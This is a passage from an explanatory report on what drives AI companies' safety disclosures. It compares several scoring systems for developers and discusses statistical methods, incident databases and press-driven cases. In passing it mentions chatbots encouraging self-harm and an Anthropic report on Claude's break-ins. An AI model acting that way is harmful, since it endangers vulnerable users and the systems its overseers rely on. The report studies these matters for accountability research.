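One commercial incentive seems to affect nearly every company. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of the risks carried out before release. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could increase a company's liability. The most plausible reading is that companies have considerable room to choose what they publish, and that their commercial position explains a good deal of what they choose. A sample of 13 companies is too small to show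 how much it explains. For example, American companies lead the others by 7.5 points on average, but removing IBM alone cuts the lead to one point.

### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House pledge by July 2024, when Apple joined. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the pledge. For each company, they looked only for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

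Two researchers marked each indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, less often than in the transparency index. The pledge's vague wording was a main cause of disagreement. For example, it commits companies to "protecting children" without defining what counts. Meta earned that point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

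The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did best on watermarking, at 92%, but many earned full marks automatically because they make no audio or image models. They did worst on securing model weights, for which the study's abstract gives an average of 17% and its detailed results give 23%. The averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has all three points in the detailed results and none in the summary. Small differences between averages mean little, since one company's score can shift an industry average by six percentage points.

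A company could keep its promise to protect its model weights and still score zero for security, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. When companies were later asked about protection against theft for the transparency index, eight of 13 described their measures. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not answering other questions, described their measures. Some companies, then, had stayed silent earlier less because of danger or secrecy than because nobody had asked them.

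#### Early signatories and Forum members

Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. These two comparisons largely overlap, because the July group consisted of the six companies now in the Forum plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, which is weak evidence, from a single company, that signing early makes little difference to a company's score without Forum membership.

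Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But its members are also among the largest AI developers. They have staff to write long documents, and a pledge about dangerous capabilities is more relevant to them than to a company that mostly uses other people's models. Size and capability are therefore obvious confounders. The scoring also slightly favours members, because it gives a point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, and most companies that earned this point did so through the Forum. The point is worth about 3 percentage points, a small part of the 34-point gap.

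The gap disappears in the transparency index, where the five Forum members averaged 38 and the other companies 42. Joining the Forum also didn't make companies more open in general. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the index's second edition, and by the third edition Amazon's score had fallen by 2 points and Meta's by 29.

Forum membership does correlate with publishing safety tests. Only five of the 16 signatories published safety evaluations that met Wang and colleagues' standard, and all five were Forum members. All 16 published something about their models' capabilities. Forum members may therefore share a norm about safety testing that does not extend to training data or computing power. Their models may also simply be the ones that most need such tests, in which case measured risk would explain the pattern just as well as peer pressure.

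#### How OpenAI and IBM change places

OpenAI has the highest score in the White House study, at 83% to IBM's 53%, but IBM has the highest in the transparency index, at 95 points to OpenAI's 35. The scores for each topic explain why the rankings differ.

| Topic (points available) | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| **White House pledges** | | |
| Red-teaming, sharing information, securing weights and rewarding reports of flaws (12) | 11 | 2 |
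| Public reporting (7) | 5 | 6 |
| Other commitments (11) | 9 | 8 |
| Total (30) | 25 | 16 |
| **Transparency index** | | |
| Training data, computing power and other inputs (34) | 3 at most | 34 |
| Risks and safeguards in the model (10) | 7 | 9 |
| Everything else (56) | 25 at least | 52 |
| Total (100) | 35 | 95 |

OpenAI's lead in the White House study comes entirely from four commitments on testing and security. IBM scores one point higher on public reporting, the only commitment about disclosure. IBM's lead in the transparency index comes largely from questions about training data and computing power, which the White House pledge did not cover. The two companies have similar scores on risks and safeguards, where the study and the index overlap most.

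Some of the difference may arise because companies were asked for information for the transparency index, while Wang and colleagues relied on documents they could find for the White House study. IBM earned no points for red-teaming or safety evaluations in the White House study. For the index, it wrote its own report, which included results from a test of harmful answers, and earned full marks on risks. IBM may also have done more testing in the meantime, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard.

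Researchers studying what drives disclosure would reach opposite conclusions about these two companies depending on which score they used. OpenAI's score in the White House data would support the idea that companies with more capable models disclose more, but its score in the index would contradict it. To explain disclosure about danger, researchers would do better to use the questions on risk alone than either total score.

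### Scoring safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored what 12 companies promised in the frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk. The study's 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

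The researchers score the framework on each criterion from 0%, if it omits the subject, to 100%, if it could hardly be better. They give more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". They also weight each criterion within its group. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another did the rest, and two more reviewed the results.

An earlier SaferAI assessment also counted system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped these, partly because large companies publish far more and could score higher through volume alone. Researchers who count pages in environmental reports have the same problem. But scoring only frameworks still rewards documentation, so a careful company that writes little will score badly.

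Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. These figures exclude companies that published nothing. Stelling and colleagues name six such companies, including Mistral and Inflection, that had promised a framework in Seoul but not produced one. Counting each as zero would lower the median to about 14%.

A company that matched the best provision among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting provisions that others have already written. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so not knowing how to set them up is a weak explanation. Like the transparency index results, these scores suggest that companies choose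 to promise less than they could, but don't show why.

Some of the highest-scoring commitments may require little sacrifice from the companies that make them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). They suggest that the other companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. A company that never expects to build a dangerous model gives up little by promising to stop if it does. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so it was partly scoring its own work.

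These scores measure what companies promise, and xAI shows how far that can differ from what they do. Its framework commits it to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. If companies responded to measured risk, xAI should have strengthened its safeguards as Grok 4 approached a threshold, or at least given an explanation.

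Other companies have also made their wording vaguer. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced this with an unspecified acceleration over "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public documents while making its internal rules stricter. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

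### Grades from expert reviewers

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement more than on fixed marks. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, under 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five companies returned it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies by letter in the areas they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area grades.

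Anthropic scored highest with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud came next, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

Besides disclosure, these grades cover how models perform on safety benchmarks, harm that products may have caused, and work for armed forces. A company could publish more and still receive a lower grade if what it published alarmed the experts. The index is therefore more useful for studying companies' overall reputation for safety than for studying what makes them publish.

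Readers also cannot see how far the experts disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute's comments suggest real differences. For companies with no published whistleblowing policy, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation.

Judges using similar criteria can rank two companies in opposite orders. The institute graded safety frameworks on SaferAI's criteria, but its own experts did the scoring, and they placed Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C−). Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead, 21% to 20%. They attribute this to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, and to Google DeepMind's more discretionary language. The institute's experts had later evidence and could weigh the criteria differently. A gap this small is weak evidence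 of which framework is better.

The Future of Life Institute reports that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that governments influenced them. But several of the same companies had weakened their pledges to pause, so fuller frameworks did not mean firmer promises. Mistral ranked last despite being based in the European Union, but this is weaker evidence against the influence of law than it seems, because EU rules also apply to foreign companies that offer models there.

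Only four companies appear in all four scoring systems.

| Company | Transparency index 2025 (out of 100) | White House pledges | Safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 41 | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 31 | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |

Anthropic ranks first in three of the four columns and is one indicator behind the leader in the other. Meta ranks last in three and is one percentage point above last place in the other. These companies compete with one another and deal with many of the same governments, so a consistent order among them is better evidence that company character matters than the gap between IBM and Midjourney is.

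The columns are not independent, though. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for frameworks. The order was also different in the 2023 transparency index, where Meta scored higher than the other three.

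## How a study can tell one driver from another

Scores like these measure the outcome researchers want to explain. Researchers also need to quantify each candidate driver and find a way to separate drivers that rise together, as capability and press attention did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Measuring the drivers

Researchers usually measure press attention by counting news stories. *How Do Companies Respond to Public Attention?*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises a study that followed more than 600 companies from 2008 to 2019. The study counted the news articles that mentioned each company in a year and the visits to its Wikipedia page. The article count measures coverage by journalists, and the visit count measures how often the public looked the company up. Neither count shows whether the attention came from a scandal or a popular product launch.

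AI developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so press coverage and disclosure rise in the same month even if no reporter has asked about safety. Disclosures also cause coverage, as Anthropic's incident reports did, and yearly counts cannot show which came first.

Researchers can measure litigation by counting the lawsuits filed against a company or adding up the damages. Filing dates are public and precise, but a count gives a trivial claim the same weight as a wrongful-death suit. Damages better reflect the size of a case, but plaintiffs choose how much to claim, many companies settle for undisclosed sums, and courts may take years to award anything.

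The usual measure of capability is a benchmark score, the share of tasks in a standard test that a model gets right. Once models get nearly everything right, the score stops rising and researchers have to switch to a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model can improve at long programming jobs without becoming more help to someone making a pathogen. Public scores also arrive late if a company is reacting to a model that only its own staff have used.

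### Why incident counts partly measure the press

Harm is the hardest driver to measure independently. Researchers mostly rely on two public databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), describes its records as documents from the popular, trade and academic press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to the AIID still submit mainly news articles. The OECD takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to pick out the incidents.

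Harms that journalists don't report rarely enter either database, so incident counts partly measure press attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the AIID receives more reports when AI attracts more public attention. A researcher who finds that developers disclose more after incidents may therefore be seeing a response to news coverage rather than to the incidents themselves.

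Self-driving cars offer a rare check on the AIID's counts, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. After Cruise paused its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero. The AIID count rose slightly because the pause itself was news, though the rise was not statistically significant. The AIID also includes some crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, so press bias need not explain all of the mismatch.

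Reported chatbot incidents also rose faster than the estimated number of harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated, largely by extending OpenAI's figures to other companies, that the number of such conversations in the United States rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%. A raw count of incidents depends on how dangerous a product is, how many people use it and how readily people report harm.

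One of the 12 entries for 2025 was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal ideation, so a company's disclosure was counted as an incident. A researcher using those data to test whether incidents explain disclosure would be counting the same statement as both.

The number of articles attached to an AIID entry cannot stand in for press attention either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that a few prolific contributors submit many of the articles, and that one of them described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. Researchers would do better to count news coverage separately and measure harm using records that do not depend on journalists. Such records are scarce for frontier developers. California and the European Union require some serious incidents to be reported to officials, but the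 officials have no duty to publish the reports.

### The panel regression

A panel is a set of repeated observations of the same companies. With one, researchers can estimate an equation such as

Dᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + b₁Aᵢₜ + b₂Cᵢₜ + b₃Hᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here D is the disclosure score of company i in period t, and A, C and H are its press attention, capability and recorded incidents. Each b is the change in the disclosure score when its driver rises by one unit and the other two stay the same. The last term, e, covers everything the equation leaves out.

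The company effect, aᵢ, gives each company its own starting level, so the study compares each company with itself over time. This removes lasting differences between companies in size, business model or conviction. Suppose one developer gets 100 news stories and publishes ten safety documents every quarter, while another gets 20 stories and publishes two. The developer with more coverage publishes more, but if its coverage doubles and it still publishes ten documents, attention probably doesn't drive its disclosure.

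The period effect, gₜ, removes whatever affects all developers equally in a given quarter, such as a summit. This keeps shared events from distorting the estimate for attention, but it also removes the influence of a law that takes effect for every developer on the same day. It likewise removes any rise in capability that all developers share, so the effect of capability can be estimated only from differences between them.

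### What happens when capability is left out

Company and period effects do not help when one developer's capability jumps and the press notices. Suppose that, in suitable units, one unit of attention truly raises disclosure by 0.1 and one unit of capability raises it by 0.5. Suppose also that capability tends to be 0.6 units higher whenever attention is one unit higher. A researcher who leaves out capability will estimate the effect of attention as

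0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

The estimate is four times the true effect. The extra 0.3 is due to capability, and more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

The estimate can also be too low. If developers kept their most capable models out of public view, capability might be 0.2 units lower for each extra unit of attention. The estimate would then be 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0, and attention would seem to have no effect.

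Including a poor measure of capability solves only part of the problem. Suppose the researcher in the first example adds a benchmark score, but random error makes up half of the variation in the score that attention does not predict. The regression then gives 0.25 for both attention and capability, so they look equally important, although capability matters five times as much. Since no benchmark measures danger exactly, some of this bias is likely in any study of AI developers.

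Controlling for attention can also mislead if capability has some of its effect through press coverage. A dangerous model may alarm reporters, whose stories then push the company to explain itself. Holding attention constant leaves out this indirect effect and understates how much capability matters overall. Researchers therefore have to decide which driver comes first before they run the regression, because they can't determine the order from its results.

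### Event studies

An event study uses timing to tell one driver from another. Researchers choose a dated event, measure behaviour before and after it, and subtract the change in a comparison group that the event did not affect. They also check whether behaviour was already changing before the event, which would cast doubt on the event as the cause.

Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, applied this method to 836 large American companies and nine issues, including climate change and gun control. They identified 40 months in which news coverage of an issue peaked, then compared companies' public statements on that issue with their statements on issues that had no peak. To illustrate with invented numbers, if statements on gun control rose from two to six while statements on each of the other issues rose from three to four, the estimated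 effect would be 4 − 1 = 3 statements.

Company statements jumped in the month when media coverage peaked and then gradually declined, with no significant trend beforehand. The pattern was the same around peaks in Google searches. But the underlying event, such as a mass shooting, may have prompted companies and journalists separately, and Conway and colleagues describe companies as responding to the same kinds of events that generate coverage. Monthly data also cannot show whether companies or journalists acted first within the month. And because the statements came from news agencies and press-release services, some of the jump could reflect journalists reporting positions they would otherwise have ignored.

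The same researchers ran an event study on 899 campaigns by advocacy groups against 357 companies. They found no significant change in the number of statements in the month a campaign began or in the six months after. A campaign is closer to pure scrutiny than a news peak because it can start without a new event, though campaigners still choose their targets.

In finance, event studies usually measure share prices. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that researchers estimate a company's normal return before an event, then test whether the return just after the announcement differs from it. The method works only for listed companies, and the period studied must be short enough to contain no other important news. It also measures the cost investors expect, not the actual cost, and misses any event the company kept secret. For AI developers,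 it could show whether investors push down a company's share price after bad safety news, which is one link in the argument that scrutiny drives disclosure.

### Comparing lags

A study can also measure how long a company took to act after the harm began, after it learned of the harm, and after the first news story. The timeline below is invented.

| Date | Event | Days until the company acts |
|---|---|---|
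| 1 March | A chatbot's medical advice injures a user | 118 |
| 10 April | The company's staff confirm the case | 78 |
| 20 June | A newspaper reports it | 7 |
| 27 June | The company publishes an account and adds a safeguard | 0 |

The company knew for 78 days before it acted, a week after the story, which suggests it was responding to the press. But the safeguard may have taken 78 days to build. Reporters also tend to ask for comment before they publish, so the pressure may have started before the story ran on 20 June. For the same reason, a safeguard added on 15 June, before the story, could also have been a response to the press.

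A pattern across many cases would be more convincing than a single case. If press coverage drives companies to act, they should act soon after a story appears, whether they had known about the harm for a week or a year, and they should seldom act on harms that never reach the press. If knowing about a harm drives them to act, they should often do so before any coverage. Testing this requires cases that got no coverage, which outsiders rarely hear about. It also requires the date the company found out, which may become public only if the company discloses it or a lawsuit brings out internal documents.

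Database dates can distort the comparison further. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that, where incident databases gave enough information to establish both dates, the recorded date came a median of 117 days after the harm began. In the invented case, a database using the date of the newspaper story would shrink the delay between harm and action from 118 days to seven, making the company's quick response to the story look like a quick response to the harm.

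### Natural experiments

Researchers cannot assign scandals to companies at random, so the best alternative is a natural experiment, in which something outside a company's control changes one driver but not the others.

A scandal at one developer could bring its rivals more questions from reporters without making their models any more dangerous. If the rivals then disclose more than similar companies outside the industry, attention is a plausible cause, much as oil companies wrote more about the environment after the Exxon Valdez spill. But a scandal can also teach rivals something about their own technology. When Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, it may have been responding to scrutiny, to new information about what models can do, or to both. A scandal over an executive's broken promise would be a better test of the effect of scrutiny than one over a technical failure.

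Rivals' incidents may also be too common to serve as experiments. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 972 cases where a company began to disclose a type of AI risk in its securities filings. In 98% of them, another company had had an incident of that type, so there were almost no periods without such incidents to compare with.

Another test uses competing news. Some incidents happen in the same week as an election or an earthquake and so get little coverage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that incidents in quiet weeks receive 60 stories on average and lead to a company statement 50% of the time, while similar incidents in busy weeks receive 20 stories and lead to a statement 30% of the time. The 40 extra stories go with a rise of 20 percentage points, or half a point per story. The timing of an earthquake does not affect a chatbot's capabilities or the harm it causes, so neither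 can explain the difference.

This works only if researchers use the date of the incident rather than the date the company disclosed it, because a company may choose a busy week to release bad news. They also need a list of incidents that does not come from the press. A press-based list would omit the incidents that competing news crowded out completely, which are the most informative.

Researchers could also compare equally severe harms that received unequal coverage. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour dramatic harms to English-speaking victims with the means to speak up. If companies fixed the well-covered cases and ignored equally serious ones that got little coverage, attention would be the likely reason. The cases would have to be similar in other respects too, since reporters may pick a case because the company behaved especially badly. California's collision reports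 would suit this design, as would comparable records for chatbots if they were published.

Sudden changes in attention to a whole industry are easier to find but harder to interpret. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as such a change for Chinese companies. After the release, companies that had talked a lot about AI while investing little in it talked even more and invested even less, relative to other companies in their industries. The paper presents this as clear causal evidence that companies exploit a fashionable topic. But ChatGPT also changed what the technology could do and what customers wanted, so its release does not isolate the effect of attention.

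### What about ten companies can show

Conway and colleagues studied 836 companies, but a study of frontier developers would have about ten. At that sample size, a correlation between attention and disclosure has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate effect would usually go undetected. Following ten companies for 12 quarters would give 120 observations, but they would provide much less evidence than 120 independent ones, because a company's habits persist from one quarter to the next.

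The companies that take part in a study may also be unusual. Most companies that Wan and colleagues contacted for the 2025 transparency index did not submit a report. Willingness to answer is close to what the index measures, so a study limited to volunteers would leave out much of the variation it needs to explain.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows how limited the evidence can be. Zhu examined whether developers that revise their safety frameworks tell readers what changed, and compared three revisions explained in prose with five explained in itemised lists. The share of important changes that the explanation failed to identify differed by eight percentage points between the two groups. Zhu checked whether chance could produce this gap with a permutation test, which recalculates the gap for every way of labelling three of the eight revisions as prose. There are only 56 ways, so even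 the largest possible gap would have a probability of 1 in 56 (1.8%) under chance alone. The eight-point gap was well within what chance could produce.

A small sample is less of a problem for describing what developers did than for explaining why they did it. Zhu collected almost every public version of the frameworks from all 12 developers that had published one. Across the revisions Zhu traced, developers' explanations failed to identify 64% of important changes under a strict standard and 30% under a lenient one. These figures describe the revisions themselves, so the choice of standard is a bigger concern than sampling error. Even a complete set of documents cannot show why developers left the changes out, because that requires knowing what they would have done under different pressure.

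A study of ten companies can still detect a very large effect or refute a sweeping claim. One well-documented case of a developer disclosing a danger that no outsider knew about would disprove the claim that developers publish only under press pressure. Anthropic's July report on Claude's break-ins comes close, although OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier had already drawn attention to the subject. To test weaker claims, researchers will probably have to combine detailed case histories with results from industries that have more companies.

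No published study appears to have used a panel regression, an event study or a natural experiment to test what drives frontier developers' safety disclosures. A related paper, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), compared AI companies' rules for reporting flaws with 319 incidents. It found that the rules concentrated on technical weaknesses, while over half of the incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or system failures. It did not test whether incidents changed the rules. The AI Incident Database's (AIID) record of company responses is too sparse to use as an outcome measure. Richards and colleagues checked 163 reports that its editors had tagged as responses and found only five official statements from the companies responsible.

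The closest test is the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, which matches incidents to the securities filings of 328 companies. It covers only companies registered with the US securities regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI accounts for more incidents in the study's data than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

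## Press attention, campaigns and staff who speak out

An AI developer can lose customers, recruits and political goodwill through bad publicity, so it may publish information or change a product to limit the loss. In May 2024 Google added short AI-written answers to its search engine, and one recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. A post about the answer went viral, news outlets reported on it, and Google improved the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and an earlier one, in which the Guardian reported that Apple contractors were listening to confidential Siri recordings. Apple apologised and stopped reviewing recordings unless users opted in.

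Successes like these are easy to remember, but they don't show how often companies wait for bad publicity to pass without changing anything, or whether publicity would get a company to fix a fault when the fix is expensive.

### When bad publicity makes safety pay

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a game to find out when the press alone could lead self-interested developers to make safe products. In each round, a developer offers one user either a safe product, which costs the developer more, or an unsafe one. The user adopts the product or refuses it. The developer benefits whenever the user adopts, but the user gains from a safe product and loses from an unsafe one.

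Users cannot see which kind of product they face. Some always adopt and some never do. Others follow a careless news outlet whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss, or pay for a reliable outlet whose verdicts are correct with probability q. Let b be the developer's benefit from an adoption, c the extra cost of safety, and s the share of users who follow the reliable outlet. The condition for safety to pay follows from the game's payoffs:

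1. Users who always adopt, never adopt or follow the careless outlet behave the same way whether the product is safe or not. They give the developer no reason to pay for safety.
2. Users who follow the reliable outlet adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Making the product safe therefore raises adoption among them by q − (1 − q), which is 2q − 1.
3. Averaged over all users, safety brings in an extra (2q − 1) × b × s. It pays if this exceeds c.

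Suppose the reliable outlet is right 90% of the time, each adoption is worth 4 to the developer, and 30% of users follow the outlet. The extra benefit of making the product safe is 0.8 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.96, so the developer does better by making it safe if that costs less than 0.96, about a quarter of the value of one adoption.

Accuracy matters as much as readership in this formula. If accuracy (q) falls to 0.7, the most a developer would pay for safety halves to 0.48. At 0.5 it is zero, however many people follow the news. Alarmed coverage that treats every developer alike therefore gives none of them a reason to be safer than the rest. This is a problem for studies that measure press attention by counting articles, because a count doesn't show whether the coverage distinguishes between developers.

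The share of users who follow reliable news also depends on how developers behave. In one run, users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 for news that is right 90% of the time. With these values, paying for news is better than refusing every product only if more than about 30% of developers are safe, and better than trusting every product only if fewer than about 88% are. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found cycles in their simulations in which users stop following the news once nearly all products are safe, some developers then cut corners on safety, and reliable news becomes worth paying for again.

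They also found that, with the same values, a population that began with half of its developers safe kept cycling, but one that began with 45% safe ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In a separate set of runs covering more than a million starting points, 38.6% ended this way. This outcome was not permanent in simulations where users and developers occasionally tried a strategy at random.

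The game's most serious omission for frontier AI is harm to people who never chose to use the product. Someone who falls ill from an engineered pathogen cannot protect themselves by refusing to use a chatbot, and the chatbot's users may have little selfish reason to follow news about that risk. The game also leaves out governments and biased outlets, and each user follows only one source. Developers can be safe or unsafe, but they cannot publish a reassuring report instead of being safe, so the game does not model disclosure.

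The same arithmetic might apply to researchers choosing an employer. They probably follow safety news more closely than customers do, which would make s larger, and a developer that needs scarce staff would lose a lot if these researchers went elsewhere. Pressure from staff could then work even when most customers ignore safety news.

### More attention, more selective disclosure

Publishing more is easier for a company under scrutiny than changing its conduct. *Floodlight or Spotlight?* (Pope, Peillex and colleagues, 2024), the study of more than 600 companies that measured attention by news articles and Wikipedia visits, tested two explanations of how attention affects environmental disclosure. In the "floodlight" explanation, companies report more fully because many people are looking and are likely to discover an omission. In the "spotlight" explanation, a company chooses what to disclose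 to impress its audience.

Companies that received more attention disclosed more selectively, meaning that the impacts they reported were light compared with the damage they caused. They reported a larger number of impacts, but the total damage they reported was no greater. In their summary for the Journal of Management Studies, the researchers call this "strategic fluffing".

Suppose a company causes 20 kinds of pollution and reports eight of them, which account for 40% of its total damage. After a burst of publicity it reports 14, but the six additions do so little damage that the reported share still rounds to 40%. The number of reported items has risen by 75%, but readers have learned almost nothing new about the harm.

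Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007 and concluded that scrutiny makes selective disclosure less common. A working-paper version by Marquis and Toffel explains the measure, which is the share of relevant pollutants that a company reports minus the share of its environmental damage that those pollutants cause. If a railway reports 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants and those 22 cause 51% of its damage, it scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A score below zero means that the company reports its more damaging pollutants and omits minor ones.

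Both studies took their environmental data from the research firm Trucost, but they measured different drivers. Pope and colleagues counted attention to each company, whether it came from admirers or critics. Marquis and his co-authors assumed, without counting attention, that companies doing more damage attract more scrutiny, and that scrutiny is more threatening in countries with many environmental groups and strong civil liberties.

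Heavier polluters disclosed less selectively. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental damage scored nearly half a standard deviation lower on selective disclosure. The number of environmental groups in a country and its civil liberties had no detectable effect by themselves. They mattered only by strengthening the tendency of heavy polluters to report their worst impacts. Critics seem to have improved disclosure where companies did enough damage to be criticized for it.

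Consistent with this, Pope and colleagues found that attention increased selective disclosure less among companies that did more damage. Together, the studies suggest that being well known encourages a company to present itself favorably, while the fear that a particular critic will find a particular omission restrains it. This fear resembles the threat of exposure in Lyon and Maxwell's model, which also makes companies with poor reputations disclose information more readily than those with good ones.

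The result for heavy polluters may reflect common industry practice more than fear of exposure. Greenhouse gases cause most of a steel or cement company's environmental damage, so a company that reports only those gases scores as very candid. It may report them because everyone in the industry does. Marquis and Toffel controlled for broad industry and for the Kyoto climate treaty, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The periods also differ, and environmental reporting became more routine after 2007.

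Media coverage can change how heavy polluters behave as well as what they report, according to a research summary from Gies College of Business (2026). These companies start with poor reputations and have more cheap improvements available, so the changes they make under scrutiny can save them money. A developer that has neglected basic safeguards might be in a similar position. One that has already made the cheap improvements would find it easier to expand its system card than to improve its safeguards further.

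Nobody can yet test AI developers for fluffing in the same way, because no equivalent of Trucost puts a price on each AI risk. The transparency index cannot substitute for such prices, because it weights every indicator equally.

### Cases where the press came first

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case of press coverage changing a frontier developer's behavior. In 2024 a Vox investigation revealed that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage. OpenAI already knew about the clauses, no model had become more dangerous, and no user had been harmed. Outsiders now knew about them too, so public attention explains their removal much better than measured risk does.

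Deleting a clause from a contract is also far easier than delaying a model, so the case is weak evidence that press coverage could force a developer to adopt a more demanding safety measure.

In an open letter of 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks do not involve breaking the law. The signatories asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI made no concessions in its reply to Computer Weekly, saying that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, and that it needed to protect confidential technology.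 Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to the magazine.

OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, the rules for staff who report wrongdoing. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full policy by July 2025, and that it did so only after the reports about its non-disparagement clauses. The other six are a rough comparison group, because they built similar products and faced similar risks but were not the subject of those reports. Unlike other oil companies, which published more after the Exxon Valdez spill, OpenAI's rivals did not publish more, at least on this subject. But the reports were about only one company, so something else about OpenAI could explain the difference.

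Publishing a policy also doesn't show that a company follows it. The contracts changed what staff were free to say, while the policy let outsiders compare OpenAI's later treatment of staff with what it had published.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less certain case. Google released the model in late March 2025 without a model card, then published a short one about three weeks later, after reporters and researchers complained. Google had called the release experimental and said a card would come with the finished version, so the complaints may only have made it publish the card sooner. Critics also said the card lacked detail. That fits the research on fluffing, but a card written in a hurry would lack detail too.

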